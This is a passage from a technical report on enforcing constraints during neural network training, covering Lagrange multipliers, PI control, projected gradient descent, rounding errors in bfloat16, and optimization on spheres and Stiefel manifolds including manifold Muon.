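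Resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint holds is simpler and did nearly as well on this task, with 85.3% test accuracy and no layer more than 1.2 points over. But it depends on knowing exactly when the constraint holds, and a noisy measurement can trigger the reset too early.

Ordinary momentum doesn't help. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that positive momentum on the multiplier is equivalent to a smoothed PI controller with a negative $\kappa$, which pushes harder when the violation is already shrinking. Adam also failed to settle when they used it for the multipliers of a small classification problem. It therefore seems wise to choose separate optimizers for the multiplier and the weights. The sample code for *Cooper*, an open-source PyTorch library (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), uses Adam for the weights and plain gradient ascent for the multiplier. The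 library also offers PI control and the augmented Lagrangian. Its sample code saves the multipliers along with the model. Without them, a resumed run would reset the multipliers to zero and at first ignore the constraint.

### The two remedies are the same

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two forms of damping are equivalent. For an equality constraint the argument takes a few lines. Under the augmented Lagrangian, the weights receive the gradient $\nabla f + (\lambda_t + \rho\, c(w_t)) \nabla c$. Call the bracket the effective multiplier, $\nu_{t+1}$. Since $\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\, c(w_t)$,

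$$\nu_{t+1} = \nu_t + \alpha\, c(w_t) + \rho\,\big(c(w_t) - c(w_{t-1})\big)$$

which is the PI rule with $\kappa = \rho$. If the starting values match, both methods pass identical gradients to the optimizer, so the weights follow the same path whether that optimizer is plain gradient descent or Adam. With inequality constraints the paths differ, because the augmented method clips at zero in two places and PI control in one, but both can settle at the same solutions.

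Because of this equivalence, the guarantees known for the augmented Lagrangian also apply to PI control. Under standard regularity conditions, a large enough $\kappa$ and small enough step sizes make every strict local solution of the constrained problem stable, including those that plain descent-ascent can't reach. This explains why PI control solved the cosine problem at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tried. The guarantee covers only runs that start close enough to a solution.

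How large $\kappa$ must be depends on the solution, so choosing it still takes some guesswork. Setting it very high brings back the steep curvature of a large fixed penalty. On the toy problem with $\eta = 0.1$, the iteration becomes unstable once $\kappa$ exceeds 17.5. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest a schedule from the older literature that raises $\kappa$ only when the violation is not shrinking fast enough.

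The equivalence also requires exactly one weight update per multiplier update. With several, most weight updates minimize the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier, and the missing curvature becomes a problem again. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case.

### A test with a 70% target

Ramirez and colleagues compared Lagrange multipliers to fixed penalty coefficients on a small classification task with 400 points in the plane, in two equal classes that a straight line can separate. They required the model's predicted probability of the first class, averaged over all points, to be at least 70%. This constraint conflicts with accuracy. Without it, the average is 50% and the model classifies 99.75% of the training points correctly.

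They tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as multiplier step sizes. They counted a result as meeting the target if it was within one percentage point of 70%.

| | Fixed coefficient | Multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|
| Values that landed on the target | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Closest result | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Training accuracy there | 74% | 84% |

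The 14 smallest coefficients left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Only the five smallest step sizes, including zero, missed the target, because the multiplier grew too slowly or not at all. Nearly all the successful runs ended with a multiplier of 1.83.

That number lies between 1 and 2.15, two neighbouring values on the grid, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might well find a coefficient in that gap that works. The experiment therefore shows only that a step size is far easier to choose than a coefficient. The coarse grid also explains the ten-point difference in accuracy, since the nearest coefficient on it overshot the target by five points. A few of the successful runs stopped at 69.9%, so a developer who needs a strict 70% should aim slightly higher.

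The multiplier added about 5% to the running time here and under 2% in a sparsity experiment. The extra work is a few arithmetic operations per constraint, so its share of the running time should shrink as models grow. Even 5% is small compared with the coefficient search in the previous section, which took seven full runs.

Multipliers can also help detect constraints that are impossible to satisfy. Platt and Barr give the example of requiring both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. In this case, $x$ settles between the two values while the two multipliers grow without limit in opposite directions. Ramirez and colleagues likewise treat a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that its constraint probably cannot be satisfied.

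### Violations during training, noise and new data

Lagrangian methods do not keep the constraint satisfied at every step. Sohrabi and colleagues judge them by the solution they reach, either in the limit or when the training budget runs out. Temporary violations may be harmless if nobody uses the model until training ends, but a checkpoint saved mid-oscillation can violate the constraint by a wide margin. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien point out that oscillations matter most when a violation during training itself causes damage, for instance to a physical system.

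The PI term is also sensitive to noise, because it reacts to differences between successive small-batch estimates of the violation, which amplifies their error. Sohrabi and colleagues had this problem when they trained a classifier on census data to give ten demographic groups equal rates of positive predictions. They updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data, using the exact violation over the whole training set, and still had to average the PI term heavily to keep it stable. All the methods they report reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7% and no further. They suspect the remaining violation comes from small batches that pull the weights in conflicting directions. Updating once per pass also means many weight steps per multiplier update, and the equivalence with the augmented Lagrangian fails in that case. Measuring a constraint over an entire training set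 takes little compute for census records but would take a lot for a large language model.

A multiplier also does not ensure that the constraint holds on new data. Chamon and Ribeiro's guarantees covered inequality constraints on averages, and *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the theory to equalities. It bounds the difference between the best achievable loss under the true constraints and the value that the Lagrangian method computes from samples. Part of this difference comes from having finitely many samples. The rest is the *duality gap*, which arises because even the best multiplier may not recover the constrained optimum in a non-convex problem.

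The duality gap can be small for a large network even though its loss is far from convex. If we could choose any function, not only those the network can represent, we could combine two functions by copying the first on some inputs and the second on the rest. With continuously distributed data, these combinations achieve the compromises between the two functions, and the gap disappears. A network flexible enough to approximate the best such function therefore has a small gap. This may be part of the reason multipliers often work in deep learning but fail on the cosine problem, which has only one variable. *AL-CoLe* (2025) relies less on this argument because it uses the augmented Lagrangian, for which it proves that the gap closes under mild conditions. It also proves guarantees for new data.

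Constraints on every data point are harder to learn from samples than constraints on averages. Boero and colleagues give each point its own multiplier, which grows large where the constraint strongly affects the solution but the data are rare. A finite sample may contain few or no such points, which weakens the guarantee. They therefore cap the multipliers at a value $R$. A capped multiplier adds at most $R$ times the violation to the loss, which is the exact penalty from the previous section with a fixed coefficient. The cap makes the result more predictable on new data by relaxing the requirement at the rare, difficult points, which may matter most for a safety constraint.

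## Projecting the weights back after each step

Penalties and multipliers change what training minimizes. *Projected gradient descent* leaves the loss alone and corrects the weights after every step:

$$w_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(w_t - \eta\, \nabla f(w_t)\big), \qquad \Pi_S(z) = \arg\min_{w \in S} \|w - z\|$$

Here $S$ is the feasible set and $\Pi_S(z)$ is its nearest point to $z$. The method has no coefficient to choose, and the weights satisfy the constraint after every step. But every step includes a second minimization problem, so the method is practical only if the nearest point can be computed quickly.

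The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives another way to read the rule. Each step minimizes a straight-line model of the loss plus a charge for moving far, over feasible points only:

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w \in S}\; \nabla f(w_t)^\top (w - w_t) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w - w_t\|^2$$

Completing the square turns this expression into the squared distance from $w$ to $w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t)$, up to constants, so the two rules give the same update. This depends on both rules using Euclidean distance, so they can differ when Adam rescales each coordinate of the step.

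### Sets with a formula for the nearest point

**A ball around the starting weights** keeps fine-tuning from changing a model much. If the limit is $\|w - w_0\| \le \delta$, the projection shortens the total change:

$$\Pi(z) = w_0 + \min\!\left(1, \frac{\delta}{\|z - w_0\|}\right)(z - w_0)$$

The projection of a point $z$ outside the ball of radius $\delta$ around $w_0$ is $w_0 + \delta (z - w_0)/\|z - w_0\|$. This point is at distance $\|z - w_0\| - \delta$ from $z$, and by the triangle inequality no point of the ball is closer. If the limit applies to each weight separately, the projection clips each weight's change from $w_0$ to $\pm\delta$. The squared distance is a sum over weights, and clipping minimizes every term.

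*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) used the per-weight limit to try to change 32 facts in BERT, an early language model, without disturbing about 34,000 others. The model initially answered 50.5% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning its last block without a limit gave 82.5% accuracy on the changed facts and 1.1% on the rest, while fine-tuning with the limit gave 77.8% and 43.4%. However, the limit was only an easily computed substitute for the real requirement of preserving the other facts. In a related test on the first block, raising the limit $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.004 raised accuracy on the changed facts from 15.6% to 71.3% but lowered it on the others from 27.8% to 17.7%. So $\delta$ needed tuning by trial, much like a penalty coefficient, even though every run satisfied its constraint.

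Projecting $z$ onto the unit sphere gives $z/\|z\|$. For a unit vector $w$, $\|w - z\|^2 = 1 + \|z\|^2 - 2\,w^\top z$, so the unit vector nearest to $z$ has the largest inner product with $z$ and therefore points in the same direction.

**A linear subspace**, or a shifted one, contains the solutions of $Aw = b$. The shortest correction is perpendicular to the set, so it has the form $A^\top \mu$. Substituting $w = z - A^\top\mu$ into $Aw = b$ gives $\mu$, and with it

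$$\Pi(z) = z - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}(Az - b)$$

provided the rows of $A$ are independent. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) applies the same formula to a network's outputs and identifies $\mu$ as the Lagrange multipliers of the projection problem.

**Projecting onto the set of vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries** requires only sorting the entries by absolute value, keeping the $k$ largest, and setting the rest to zero. This gives the smallest distance because setting an entry to zero adds its square to the squared distance.

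**Matrices with a cap on their singular values** have the projection

$$\Pi(Z) = \sum_i \min(\sigma_i, \sigma_{\max})\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The Frobenius distance between two matrices is at least the distance between their sorted lists of singular values, and clipping a matrix's singular values attains this lower bound.

Computing all the singular values at every step is slow, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues compared faster substitutes in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). Dividing the matrix by its largest singular value enforces a cap of one but shrinks the other values too. Resetting only the largest value, which they call a "spectral hammer", gives no guarantee, because one update can push several values over the cap. Their "soft cap" approximates the clipping with polynomials, and they prove that it maintains the bound when the optimizer is Muon, whose updates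 have a known maximum size. Capping need not stop a matrix from learning, because its smaller singular values can still grow and its top direction can still rotate (*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, 2026).

Newhouse and colleagues capped the weight matrices to bound how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A 145-million-parameter language model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to guarantee anything useful, even though the training method still controlled every matrix. In practice, this network stayed far from the worst case. On one large batch, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline.

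### Why the stopping points are right for convex sets

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but its boundary circle is not. On a closed convex set, plain projected gradient descent stops at exactly the points that satisfy the first-order condition for a constrained minimum.

Let $w$ be the nearest point of $S$ to $z$. Then for every other point $y$ in $S$,

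$$(z - w)^\top (y - w) \le 0$$

If this product were positive for some $y$, a short move from $w$ towards $y$ would stay inside $S$ and end closer to $z$. Conversely, any $w$ in $S$ that satisfies the inequality for all $y$ is the nearest point. A step leaves $w$ unchanged when $w$ is the nearest point to $z = w - \eta \nabla f(w)$. Substituting this $z$ and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\nabla f(w)^\top (y - w) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y \text{ in } S$$

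which means that no permitted direction lowers the loss to first order. This is the definition of a constrained stationary point. As the textbook *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) notes, the condition does not depend on $\eta$. If the loss is convex as well, every such point is a global minimum.

For $(x-2)^2$ with the constraint $x \le 1$, a gradient step from $x = 1$ leads to $1 + 2\eta$, and the projection returns it to 1. The quadratic penalty with $\rho = 9$ stopped at 1.1 on this problem. Dividing the size of the projection's correction, $2\eta$, by $\eta$ gives the Lagrange multiplier, 2, which measures how strongly the loss pushes against the constraint.

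### What the sphere and sparse vectors lose

If the constraint set is not convex, the nearest point may not be unique. Every point of a sphere is equally close to the centre, and when a projection keeps only the $k$ largest entries, two entries can tie for the $k$-th largest. Projection can also move two points further apart, which never happens with a convex set. For example, $(0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0)$ project to opposite sides of the unit circle.

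The sphere also has bad stopping points. Suppose the loss is $a^\top w$ for a fixed unit vector $a$. On the sphere, it is lowest at $-a$ and highest at $a$. From $a$, a gradient step leads to $(1 - \eta)a$, and rescaling returns it to $a$, so the worst point is a fixed point for any $\eta$ below 1. Projecting onto the solid ball would leave $(1 - \eta)a$ unchanged, and training would continue to $-a$. The fixed point probably matters little in practice, because each step on the sphere multiplies a small sideways displacement by $1/(1 - \eta)$, so noise is enough to escape.

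The problem can be harder to escape with sparse vectors. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\|w - (3, 2)\|^2$ and at most one weight can be nonzero. The best choice is $(3, 0)$, where the loss is 2. At $(0, 2)$ the loss is 4.5, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ leads to $(3\eta, 2)$. If $\eta$ is below $2/3$, the second entry is still larger, so the projection sets the first to zero and training stays at $(0, 2)$. If $\eta$ is above $2/3$, the method switches to the first entry.

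The fixed points thus depend on the learning rate. *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization* (2012) introduced the term *L-stationarity* for this condition, with $L = 1/\eta$, and showed that the optimum satisfies it if $L$ exceeds a bound on the loss's curvature. That bound is 1 in the example, so for learning rates between $2/3$ and 1, the good point is a fixed point and the bad one is not. Neural networks usually need much smaller learning rates relative to their steepest curvature, so an early choice of which entries to keep may be hard to undo.

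### The 2017 study of hard output constraints

When a constraint applies to a network's outputs, there is rarely a formula for projecting the weights onto the feasible set. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) tried projecting onto a linear approximation of the constraints instead. Their network estimated the 3D positions of 17 body joints from a photograph, using 162,008 images of people walking. Six constraints required symmetry, for example that the left and right forearms have equal length.

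Write $c(w)$ for the vector of violations and $J$ for the matrix of its derivatives. In this report's notation, each step $d$ solves

$$\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac{1}{\eta} I & J^\top \\ J & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} d \\ \lambda \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -\nabla f(w) \\ -c(w) \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row makes $d$ a gradient step on the Lagrangian, and the bottom row requires $d$ to cancel the violation to first order. Solving for $d$ gives the linear-subspace projection from above, applied to the approximated constraints. The matrix has more rows than the network has weights, so Márquez-Neila and colleagues never stored it. They used an iterative solver that needs only products with $J$ and its transpose, which backpropagation can compute. To reduce computation further, they enforced the constraints at each step on only 128 random images or on the 16 with the worst violations.

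An ordinary quadratic penalty trained with Adam gave the best results, although hard constraints had been expected to do better. Hard constraints with plain gradient steps were nearly as good, but with an Adam-like step they did poorly. The hard methods did not satisfy the constraints perfectly even on the training images. They were also slower, taking 3 to 32 seconds per iteration with plain steps and 103 with the Adam-like step, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 for the penalties.

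Márquez-Neila and colleagues blame the changing subset of images, since a step that satisfies the constraints on one batch can violate them on the previous one. Similar constraints make this worse. Two nearly parallel lines may cross far from the current point, and an exact solver will move all the way to that crossing. To test this explanation, they searched a million-dimensional space for a point lying on all 200 spheres with slightly different centres, enforcing 20 random spheres at a time. The penalty reduced the violations smoothly, while the hard method behaved erratically and often increased violations of the constraints it was enforcing.

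This is good evidence against projecting onto a different small set of output constraints at each step. We can infer little from it about keeping a weight vector at length one, because a single formula enforces that whole constraint every time.

Roy, Hauberg and Krämer (2025), in *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers*, returned to the linearized step with a better solver and networks of up to 50 million parameters. Their rule adds a factor $\gamma$ that controls how much of the violation each step tries to remove, and with $\gamma = 1$ it matches the plain-gradient step from 2017. In one test, they required an image classifier's internal features to rotate along with the image. The measured violation fell from 743.51 to 0.27, while the error rate rose from 10.5% to 14.7%. The comparison was with an unconstrained network, so it doesn't overturn the 2017 result about penalties. They also enforce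 constraints on small batches, but leave the convergence of that version as an open question.

Other researchers moved the projection from the weights to the outputs. *Pinet* (2025) adds a final layer that projects each output onto its feasible set, and trains the network through that layer. The constraint then also holds on new inputs, and the projection involves only the outputs, which numbered 51 in the 2017 network. For nonlinear constraints, *HardNet++* (2026) repeatedly applies small linearized corrections inside the network. Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, prove that Adam converges when such layers enforce linear constraints. In a test with four linear constraints, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) found persistent violations with a penalty and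 none with a projection layer. These methods need a formula for the permitted outputs, and although one exists for limb lengths, no formula defines which answers are harmless.

### How the property slips afterwards

A projection guarantees the property only until something else changes the weights. Rounding is the easiest cause to miss. Many training runs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. Rounding to this format turns the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0.6016, 0.8008)$, which has length 1.0016. Such errors can add up. In *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied 46 matrices that they had projected to be orthogonal. The product deviated from orthogonality by 0.000015 in 32-bit arithmetic and by 0.051 in bfloat16, twenty times what their method allows.

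Rounding after a projection can reintroduce the removed component with the opposite sign. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems and removed the part of the weight change that lay along a few sensitive directions. They computed the projection in 32-bit precision, then rounded to bfloat16. After rounding, the component along the main direction was 30% to 44% of its original size and had the opposite sign.

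The reason is that this direction is concentrated in very few weights, whereas training had changed many weights slightly. Rounding erased the small changes, and with them about 36% of the component along the direction. The subtraction made large changes to a few weights, so nearly all of it survived, and it removed more than was left. Accuracy was 45.7%, almost the same as before training, which made it look as if the rest of the weight change had taught the model nothing. When Lin and colleagues checked the projection on the rounded weights, accuracy was 53.8%. Their correction repeats

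$$d \leftarrow d - U U^\top \big[Q(w_0 + d) - Q(w_0)\big]$$

until the remaining component is within tolerance. Here $d$ is the weight change, the columns of $U$ are the forbidden directions and $Q$ rounds to bfloat16.

The projection should be the last operation in each step, because operations that follow it can change the vector's length again. Weight decay with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies a unit vector's length by 0.9999, which has little effect in one step but reduces the length to 0.905 after a thousand steps without projection. Clipping every entry of $(0.6, 0.8)$ to at most 0.7 reduces the length from 1 to 0.922 in a single step.

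Many developers also average several checkpoints to get a better final model. An average of points in a convex set stays in the set, but an average of points on a sphere generally falls inside the sphere. The mean of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose length is 0.707. Two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ have a mean of length $\cos(\theta/2)$, so averaging checkpoints from late in a run may reduce the length very little. The average of two $k$-sparse vectors can have up to $2k$ nonzero entries. Projecting the average restores the property, but developers then need to retest task performance.

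### What to log and when to project again

A training run should log the *residual*, the amount by which the current weights miss the constraint. For a unit vector, the residual is $|\,\|w\| - 1\,|$; for linear equations, $\|Aw - b\|$; for an orthogonal matrix, the spectral norm of $W^\top W - I$; and for a cap on the largest singular value, the amount by which that value exceeds the cap. It should be computed in 32-bit precision from the rounded weights that the network uses. With many matrices, the maximum residual is more informative than the mean, which can hide one bad matrix. The residual should be checked again if the weights are averaged or compressed before release.

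For a unit vector, checking costs about as much as projecting, so one may as well project every time. Orthogonal matrices are more expensive, and Zhao and colleagues project them only when the residual requires it. They fine-tune a model by multiplying a weight matrix by $I + S$, where $S^\top = -S$. This is a rotation to first order, and because

$$(I + S)^\top (I + S) = I - S^2$$

its deviation from orthogonality is exactly the square of the spectral norm of $S$. They read that norm after every update, and when it reaches 0.1 they replace $I + S$ by the nearest orthogonal matrix, merge it into the weights and reset $S$ to zero. No input then passes through a transform that stretches any direction by more than 0.5%.

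The number of projections this took varied from 10 in one setting to 1,872 in another, so no fixed schedule would have suited both. Projecting once per pass through the data let the norm reach anywhere from 0.17 to 1.65. Projecting after every step did not measurably improve accuracy and made steps 4.5% to 27.5% slower. A penalty on $S$ did worse, either leaving the norm above 0.1 or lowering the score on one language task by up to 13.9 points.

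Waiting until the end of training to project the weights did not work either. In a test of how much general ability a model keeps after fine-tuning, a model trained without projection lost 10.82 points more than one projected once per pass. Projecting the finished weights recovered only 0.24 of those points.

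## Moving along the constraint surface

If the feasible set is a smooth surface, or *manifold*, the optimizer can aim each step along the surface instead of projecting back from wherever the step lands. In the method Thinking Machines describe, the optimizer first finds the best direction in the *tangent space*, which contains the directions that preserve the constraint to first order. It then moves in that direction by the learning rate and applies a retraction to return to the surface.

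For a unit vector $w$ and gradient $g$, the tangent part of the gradient is $g_T = g - w\,(w^\top g)$, and the full update is

$$w \leftarrow \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}\left(w - \eta\,\frac{g_T}{\|g_T\|}\right)$$

The tangent step increases the vector's length from 1 to $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which is about 1.005 when the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, and dividing by this length restores it to 1. Each step then turns the vector by 0.0997 radians, almost exactly the learning rate. Without the division, the length would grow to about 1.41 after 100 steps.

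With plain gradient descent, projecting after each step gives nearly the same path as stepping along the tangent. Rescaling $w - \eta g$ to length one turns $w$ in the same direction as the tangent step $w - \eta g_T$, but roughly $1/(1 - \eta\, w^\top g)$ times as far. If $\eta\, w^\top g$ is 0.5, the distance roughly doubles. For small learning rates the factor is close to one. The two methods also agree to first order on other smooth surfaces. The difference matters more for optimizers that fix the size of the step, such as Muon, because the projection then cancels part of that fixed-size step.

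### Matrices with perpendicular rows

The same idea works for a matrix $Q$ whose rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so that $QQ^\top = I$. These matrices form the *Stiefel manifold*. After a change $\Delta$,

$$(Q+\Delta)(Q+\Delta)^\top = I + (\Delta Q^\top + Q\Delta^\top) + \Delta\Delta^\top$$

The change is tangent if the bracket is zero, which means that $\Delta Q^\top$ is antisymmetric (equal to minus its own transpose). To make an arbitrary direction $Z$ tangent, one subtracts the part that would break the constraint:

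$$\Pi_Q(Z) = Z - \mathrm{sym}(ZQ^\top)\,Q, \qquad \mathrm{sym}(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$$

Multiplying the result by $Q^\top$ gives $ZQ^\top$ minus its symmetric part, which is antisymmetric as required.

For example, let $Q$ be the two-by-two identity matrix and let $Z$ have rows $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 3)$. The symmetric part has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which is a pure rotation. A step of 0.1 against this direction gives the rows $(1, -0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$. They are still perpendicular, and each has length 1.005, as on the sphere. In larger matrices, a tangent step can also tilt the rows towards each other by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$.

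### Four retractions

A retraction must return $Q$ unchanged when the step is zero and agree with the step to first order. *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) proves that the two most common constructions, polar and QR, satisfy both conditions. Both constructions multiply the matrix after the step, $A = Q + \Delta$, by an inverse square root of $AA^\top$.

The polar retraction computes $(AA^\top)^{-1/2}A$, using the symmetric square root of $AA^\top$. The result is the nearest matrix with perpendicular unit rows, so this retraction is also the Euclidean projection. The QR retraction computes $L^{-1}A$, where $L$ is triangular and $LL^\top = AA^\top$. It rescales the first row without changing its direction, then removes each later row's components along the earlier rows and rescales what remains. The result therefore depends on the order of the rows. *Optimization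 without Retraction on the Random Generalized Stiefel Manifold* (2024) lists both formulas for a broader family of constraints.

The Cayley retraction writes the step as $\Delta = Q\Omega$, with $\Omega$ antisymmetric, and multiplies $Q$ by an exact rotation:

$$Q\,(I + \tfrac{1}{2}\Omega)(I - \tfrac{1}{2}\Omega)^{-1}$$

For a matrix with $m$ rows, the inverse reduces to a linear system of size $2m$. *Stiefel-AdamW* (2026) avoids solving this system by repeating $Y \leftarrow Q + \frac{1}{2}(Q+Y)\,\Omega$, and each repetition reduces the error by about one more power of the step size. It proves that a small error in the retraction loosens its bound on the optimizer's performance only in proportion to that error.

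Finally, a polynomial can approximate the polar retraction. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, whose answer is largely no, write $E = AA^\top - I$ and replace the inverse square root by

$$p(E) = I - \tfrac{1}{2}E + \tfrac{3}{8}E^2 - \tfrac{5}{16}E^3 + \tfrac{35}{128}E^4$$

For a tangent step $\Delta$, they prove that $QQ^\top$ then differs from the identity by at most $\frac{63}{128}\|\Delta\|^{10}$ in spectral norm. When $\|\Delta\| = 0.1$, the bound is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, far below the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

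| Retraction | Error in $QQ^\top$ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| QR | rounding only | a matrix factorization |
| Polar | rounding only, if computed exactly | a singular value decomposition, or repeated matrix products |
| Cayley | rounding only, if solved exactly | a linear system, or repeated matrix products |
| Polynomial | about half the tenth power of the step size | a few matrix products |

In the two-by-two example, the polar and QR retractions turn $Q$ by 0.0997 radians and the Cayley retraction turns it by 0.0999, while moving exactly along the surface would turn it by 0.1. Because these differences are so small, the choice of retraction usually depends on speed. Graphics processors multiply matrices very quickly but are less suited to factorizations.

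Hu and colleagues at first chose the polynomial's order at each step from the size of $E$. Reading that value made the GPU wait for the CPU, so they fixed the order at four. Rounding errors still build up, so they compute the exact polar factor at 50 evenly spaced steps, whatever the length of the run. With the constraint applied to blocks of up to 32 rows, their optimizer ran less than 2% slower than Muon. The overhead would be larger for a whole square matrix, where they calculate that the projection and retraction would add nearly half as many operations as the iteration Muon already uses to even out the singular values.

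The polar and QR retractions start afresh from the current matrix, which removes errors from earlier steps. The Cayley retraction multiplies $Q$ by a rotation, which leaves $QQ^\top$ unchanged, so those errors remain. Dividing by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ on the sphere has a similar weakness, since the result has length one only if the vector did before the step. Ablin and Peyré (2021), in *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction*, warn that accumulated errors can take such methods far from the surface.

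### Momentum after a step

Momentum averages gradients from several past steps, but each step changes the tangent space. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ lies on the unit circle and the momentum moves it in the direction $(0, 1)$. After a step of 0.1 and a retraction, $w$ is $(0.995, 0.0995)$. The momentum is no longer tangent to the circle at $w$, and has an outward component about a tenth of its length.

If the optimizer uses this momentum unchanged, the next step ends at length 1.015 instead of 1.005. Dividing by the actual length would still restore the constraint exactly, but dividing by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ would leave the vector about 1% too long. Old momentum can therefore violate the constraint only if the retraction assumes the step is tangent. Otherwise it only makes the distance travelled less predictable.

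The simplest repair is to project the momentum again at the new point. This gives $(-0.099, 0.990)$, with length 0.995. *Vector transport* moves the momentum along with the weights instead. On the sphere, it can rotate the momentum by the same angle as $w$, giving $(-0.0995, 0.995)$ and preserving its length. The loss from projecting is small compared with ordinary forgetting, because momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ already shrinks old gradients by 10% per step, and the projection removes only another 0.5%. (Adam's second moment holds squared sizes for each coordinate, not a direction, so neither repair applies to it directly.)

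Hu and colleagues compared three ways of handling momentum in a language model with 360 million parameters, in which each row of the weight matrices moved on its own sphere. Using ordinary momentum and projecting every update gave a final loss of 2.4621. Making the gradients tangent before averaging them gave 2.4637, and also transporting the average gave 2.4628. The first method's loss varied by 0.0015 across three random seeds, so these differences are about as large as the noise. Transport seems unnecessary at the small step sizes of language-model training, at least on spheres. Hu and colleagues did not report the same test for larger orthogonal blocks.

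Storing rotations instead of directions also avoids the problem. If $\Omega$ is antisymmetric, $Q\Omega$ is tangent at every $Q$, and an average of antisymmetric matrices is also antisymmetric. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) keep their momentum in this form in *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold*, so every update built from it is tangent. The drawback is memory, since for a weight matrix of 128 rows and 3,072 columns, $\Omega$ has 3,072 rows and columns, or 24 times as many entries as the weights.

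### Manifold Muon

Muon gives every singular value of its update the same size, which limits how much one step can change the matrix's effect on any input. Projecting the update onto the tangent space changes these singular values. For example, if $Q$ is the two-by-two identity and Muon proposes the matrix with rows $(0.6, -0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, the projection reduces both singular values from 1 to 0.8. In a larger matrix they would usually shrink by different amounts, and making them equal again would generally move the update out of the tangent space.

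Jeremy Bernstein's 2025 essay for Thinking Machines imposes both requirements at once. Given the gradient $G$, *manifold Muon* looks for the update $A$ that solves

$$\min_A\; \mathrm{trace}(G^\top A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad AQ^\top + QA^\top = 0$$

where $\|A\|_2$ is the spectral norm. The objective is the change in loss that a straight-line approximation predicts. This problem is convex, so Lagrange multipliers solve it without the difficulties they have with the loss of a network. Let $S$ be a symmetric matrix of multipliers for the tangency condition, and let $\mathrm{msign}$ be the operation that sets all nonzero singular values to one. For fixed $S$, the best update is

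$$A = -\eta\,\mathrm{msign}(G + SQ)$$

With $S = 0$ this is Muon's update. At each training step, the algorithm runs a small Lagrangian optimization, repeatedly measuring how far $A$ is from being tangent and adjusting $S$ in proportion to $AQ^\top + QA^\top$. It then applies the update and performs a polar retraction by replacing the weights with their $\mathrm{msign}$.

Bernstein tested the method on a small image classifier trained for three passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The method reached higher test accuracy than AdamW but took longer per step. Because AdamW lacks both the constraint and Muon's balanced updates, the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

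In August 2026, Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba (2026), in *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update*, showed that the inner loop is unnecessary. In the notation used here, their solution is

$$A = -\eta\, Q\,\mathrm{msign}\big(\mathrm{skew}(Q^\top G)\big), \qquad \mathrm{skew}(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$$

The derivation searches over antisymmetric matrices $\Omega$ instead of tangent matrices. Every $Q\Omega$ is tangent, and its spectral norm is no larger than that of $\Omega$. Proving the converse is harder and uses a 1982 theorem on filling in a missing block of a matrix without increasing its norm. The theorem implies that every tangent matrix of spectral norm at most one equals $Q\Omega$ for some antisymmetric $\Omega$ whose norm is also at most one. The predicted change in loss depends only on the antisymmetric part of $Q^\top G$, so the problem reduces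 to Muon's ordinary one, which $\mathrm{msign}$ solves. For a matrix with a single row, the formula gives the normalized tangent step on the sphere.

If the matrix has at least twice as many columns as rows, the method can do its main computation on a smaller $2m \times 2m$ matrix, where $m$ is the number of rows. In general, the amount of computation grows with matrix size at the same rate as Muon's. The experiments timed single updates on random matrices on a desktop processor, so they do not show how well the method trains a network.

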